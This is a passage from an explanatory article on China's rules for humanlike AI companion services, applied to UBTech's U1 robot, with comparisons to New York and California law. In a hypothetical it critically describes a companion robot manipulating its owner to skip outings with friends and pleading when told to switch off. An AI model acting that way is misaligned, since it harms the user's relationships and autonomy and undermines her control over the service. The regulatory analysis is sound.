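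The two-hour reminder also changed. The draft would have required services to tell people they were using AI when they logged in and again every two hours, according to Scientific American's *China’s Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone*. In the final version, the two-hour message is about how long the person has been talking. Companies must still make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, and must remind them more prominently if there are signs of excessive dependence.

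The time reminder will do little for U1 owners, partly because the robot's battery life is short and partly because the rules don't define "continuous" use. Someone who talks to a plugged-in U1 for 110 minutes four times a day would spend more than seven hours with it and might never get the reminder.

### Does the law reach a robot that works offline?

UBTech could argue that the rules are about online services and that it sells a machine. The final version helps this argument a little because it mentions only services, while the December draft covered "products or services".

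The argument is still weak. The definition doesn't require an internet connection, so running the emotional model on a chip inside the robot wouldn't exempt the U1. The rules list text, images, audio and video as examples of how a service may reach people, and the U1 uses audio when it talks. UBTech also advertises a character that remembers its owner and develops over months, which is a very clear case of continuing emotional interaction. The same character is available in a phone app, which is plainly a service.

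Whether the rules apply could depend on how the robot is used. A U1 that greets visitors in one of Yongda's car showrooms and answers questions about cars probably counts as customer service, which is exempt. If the dealer rents that robot to a widower for a month, the exemption no longer applies. The robots at the South Korean theme park are presumably outside the rules because they don't serve the public in China.

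It's harder to say who the provider is, because the Measures place most duties on "providers" without defining the word. UBTech is the obvious candidate because it designs the robot and runs the app. But another company might supply the language model, JD.com takes the orders, and a dealer may rent the robots out. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin criticise this gap in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), published in Sun Yat-sen University's social science journal. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. UBTech might then be responsible for what the robot says, and the dealer for checking who rents it.

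UBTech's advertising could also bring in other regulators. Under Article 31, a companion service that involves health care must also follow the health authorities' rules. UBTech lists psychological support among the U1's uses, so it may have to drop that claim or follow those rules too.

### "Please don't go out tonight"

Suppose a woman tells her U1 that she's meeting friends for dinner. The robot replies that it will be lonely without her and asks her to stay in.

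Item 5 of Article 8 is the obvious rule to apply, but a single remark from the robot probably doesn't break it, since she may laugh and go out anyway. The ban applies much more clearly if the robot says something similar every Friday and she gradually stops seeing her friends.

Article 19 applies if she also tells the robot to switch off and it keeps pleading. An inspector could test that in five minutes without knowing anything about her friends. But the article only protects people who want to leave the service, so a robot that pleads with her not to leave the flat, and stops when she asks it to, may be within the rules.

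The ban on emotional manipulation applies only if the manipulation leads the user to make an unreasonable decision that harms their lawful rights or interests. Missing a job interview might count, but missing one dinner hardly would.

The words alone aren't enough to decide the matter either, because a robot that asks its owner to stay at home during a typhoon warning is helping her.

### How could an inspector prove the harm?

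An inspector could start by testing the robot's behaviour, telling it a hundred times, in different words, that its owner is going out with friends and counting how often it tries to stop her. The inspector could then repeat the test with a trip to the shops. If the robot objected only to outings with friends, UBTech would need to explain why.

The inspector would next have to find out why the robot objects. Article 10 concerns the company's goals, so the inspector doesn't have to show that anyone lost a friend. Useful evidence would include the instructions UBTech gives the language model, the conversations it used for training and the targets it sets its staff. A target of more hours of use per owner would look bad, but it wouldn't prove that the company wanted to replace anyone's friends.

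Proving damage to one woman's relationships is much harder. She may be seeing less of her friends because she changed jobs, fell out with one of them, or was already withdrawing when she bought the robot. *我们还是理性人吗？* (2026), a Fudan University report by Xin Yanyan and colleagues, describes the same problem in American lawsuits. The harm builds up over long use and depends partly on the user's vulnerability, so a company can blame her state of mind or her circumstances.

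Evidence from many owners would be better. UBTech could send half of them a software update that stops the pleading, give the rest the same update three months later, and compare how often the two groups spend time with other people in the meantime. If the first group does so more often, the old software was probably doing harm. The Measures don't require such a test.

Chen Zihan explains in Legal Daily's *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026) that checking single messages isn't enough, because every message can be acceptable by itself while the whole conversation amounts to emotional manipulation. Chen therefore sees the Measures as a move from regulating content to regulating relationships, which means looking at a product's design and purpose.

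A company must assess the safety of a new service at launch, whatever its size, and send a report to the provincial internet regulator. The report must cover, among other things, how long people use the service and how it handles users in crisis. But Just Security points out that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence or for contact with other people. UBTech doesn't appear to have published an assessment of the U1, and the rules don't require it to.

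### A fine smaller than the price of a robot

If no other law sets a penalty, regulators can warn a company, criticise it publicly and order it to fix the problem by a deadline. They can also make it stop registering new users. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can shut the service down and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the service endangered someone's life or health and harm resulted.

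The highest ordinary fine is therefore less than the price of one U1 Lite, and the highest possible fine is about 30,000 yuan more than the price of a U1 Pro. UBTech would worry far more about a shutdown of the service. So would the robot's owners, because a shutdown could take the companion away from those who depend on it most. Stopping new registrations first would protect future customers without punishing existing ones.

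### What the industry asked for

On 4 July, four days after the launch, the China Machinery Industry Federation and a humanoid robot association known as the "Hundred" forum (中国人形机器人百人会) published an appeal on companion humanoids. The Chinese Institute of Electronics and others founded the forum in 2023 under the guidance of the industry ministry. The forum led work on a framework of humanoid standards that came out in May 2025, according to IT之家's *规范引导情感陪伴人形机器人健康发展，两协会联合倡议* (2026).

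The appeal asks companies to consider safety and ethics in design, development, advertising and use. It also asks them to protect personal information and prevent physical injuries. The rest is mostly about helping the industry grow, for example through shared platforms and more research on core technology.

CCTV's report of the appeal (2026) does not mention emotional dependence or human relationships, although people had been arguing about both for a month. The word "ethics" could cover both, but a company could follow every specific request in the appeal and still build a robot that begs its owner to stay at home. The appeal is voluntary, and the report mentions no penalty for ignoring it.

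The point about advertising may be the most useful. UBTech had just promised customers a companion that would never betray them and software that recognised their emotions with over 90% accuracy. The report doesn't name UBTech, but the two bodies were very likely thinking of the U1.

### UBTech's own promises

UBTech's adults-only rule partly meets the ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors, but a robot in a living room talks to whoever is there, including a visiting grandchild. Article 14 also requires providers to identify underage users and switch to a special mode or take other approved measures. The U1 could perhaps estimate a visitor's age with the cameras in its eyes, but some parents would object to that more than to the conversation.

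At the launch, UBTech also announced an ethics committee for AI and robotics to review the company's projects, assess risks and monitor them afterwards. 顾 calls the committee hastily formed, since UBTech had begun looking for outside advisers only a week earlier, and sees its creation as a tacit admission that the product raises ethical concerns.

The committee came too late to influence whether the male version should look like the hero of a romance game, because by 30 June UBTech had already designed the robot and taken reservations for four weeks. It could still have reviewed the software before the first deliveries in September. UBTech doesn't appear to have named the committee's members or published any decision since, so it is impossible to tell whether the committee has changed anything.

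UBTech may not have created the committee entirely by choice. On 2 April, ten government departments issued trial rules on AI ethics reviews, according to Han Kun. Those rules already require ethics committees, and expert review for some high-risk work, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). UBTech deserves some credit for recruiting outsiders, and will deserve much more if it lets them delay a product and publish their objections.

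The company's other main promise is that users control their data and that the robot stores it locally in encrypted form. Local storage would go further than the Measures require, since a company may keep conversations on its servers if it protects them. Under the Measures, owners must be able to copy and delete their chat history, and a copy could matter a lot to an attached owner if the robot breaks. Companies also need separate consent before they train a model on sensitive conversations.

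An outside laboratory could check part of the promise fairly easily by disconnecting a U1 from the internet to see what still works, then reconnecting it and measuring how much data leaves the house during a private conversation. The robot may send some data out, because its slower model probably runs on UBTech's servers.

Complete privacy would also create a safety problem. If an owner says that she wants to die, UBTech has to step in and contact someone. A robot that kept all conversations private would have to recognise the danger and raise the alarm on its own, using emotion software whose error rates nobody outside the company knows. The rules also require companies to collect an emergency contact where necessary, but the loneliest customers may not have anyone to name.

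### What has happened since July

The biggest visible effect of the Measures has been on phone apps. Doubao and Qianwen, which had roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March, removed their custom characters. ByteDance sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, which is built for chatting with characters. Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated that same day, states only that the app "may" require age checks, according to Just Security. Many users may therefore have continued their relationships with characters on Maoxiang.

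As of early December, no regulator seems to have announced a penalty against UBTech or any other maker of companion robots. Few people have owned a U1 long enough to complain, so the lack of penalties isn't strong evidence that the companies are behaving well.

People also disagree about how clear the rules are. Shi Jia, writing in Outlook magazine (*时评｜AI拟人互动新规锚定科技向善*, 2026), thinks they draw clear red lines, while Dong and Wang think key concepts still need work. Dong and Wang have the better case, at least for adults, because nobody has defined how much flattery is excessive. The ban on virtual partners for minors is clear.

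On the day the rules took effect, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told Xinhua that more detailed supervision and supporting standards were still needed. The state's ethics guidance on intelligent robots and the draft standard on intimate contact are a start, but the guidance isn't a law and the standard isn't final, so neither gives inspectors much to enforce yet.

### How New York and California differ

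New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. The table compares them with the Measures. Its information on the two state laws comes from the Fudan report.

| | China | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users it's AI | Always | At the start of each conversation and every three hours | If a reasonable person could be misled, and for known minors |
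| Break or time reminder | Every two hours, all ages | None | Every three hours, known minors only |
| Emotional dependence in adults | Companies may not induce it | Not covered | Not covered |
| Who enforces it | Government departments | The state's attorney general | Users who suffer harm can sue |
| Money at stake | Up to 200,000 yuan | Up to $15,000 a day | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher |

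China's rules prohibit more than New York's but set lower fines. New York's maximum daily penalty is about 102,000 yuan at the exchange rate on the day after the U1's launch, slightly more than the highest ordinary fine under the Measures.

Xin and colleagues think both states rely too much on the idea that users are rational and can look after themselves once they know the facts. An early version of California's bill would have limited unpredictable rewards designed to keep minors chatting, but lawmakers removed that limit before the bill became law. The report recommends more interruptions at risky moments, including cooling-off periods, late-night limits and referrals to real people. It also acknowledges that strict rules could deprive some people of a service that helps them.

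The Chinese approach has a drawback too. According to Just Security, companies that aren't sure what the rules mean make fast, blunt decisions. People who had done nothing wrong lost companions they had talked to for years. American law would have allowed those companions, but it would also do little for the woman whose robot begs her to stay in. If New York's law covered her U1, she would be reminded every three hours that it isn't human, but she presumably knew that when she bought it.
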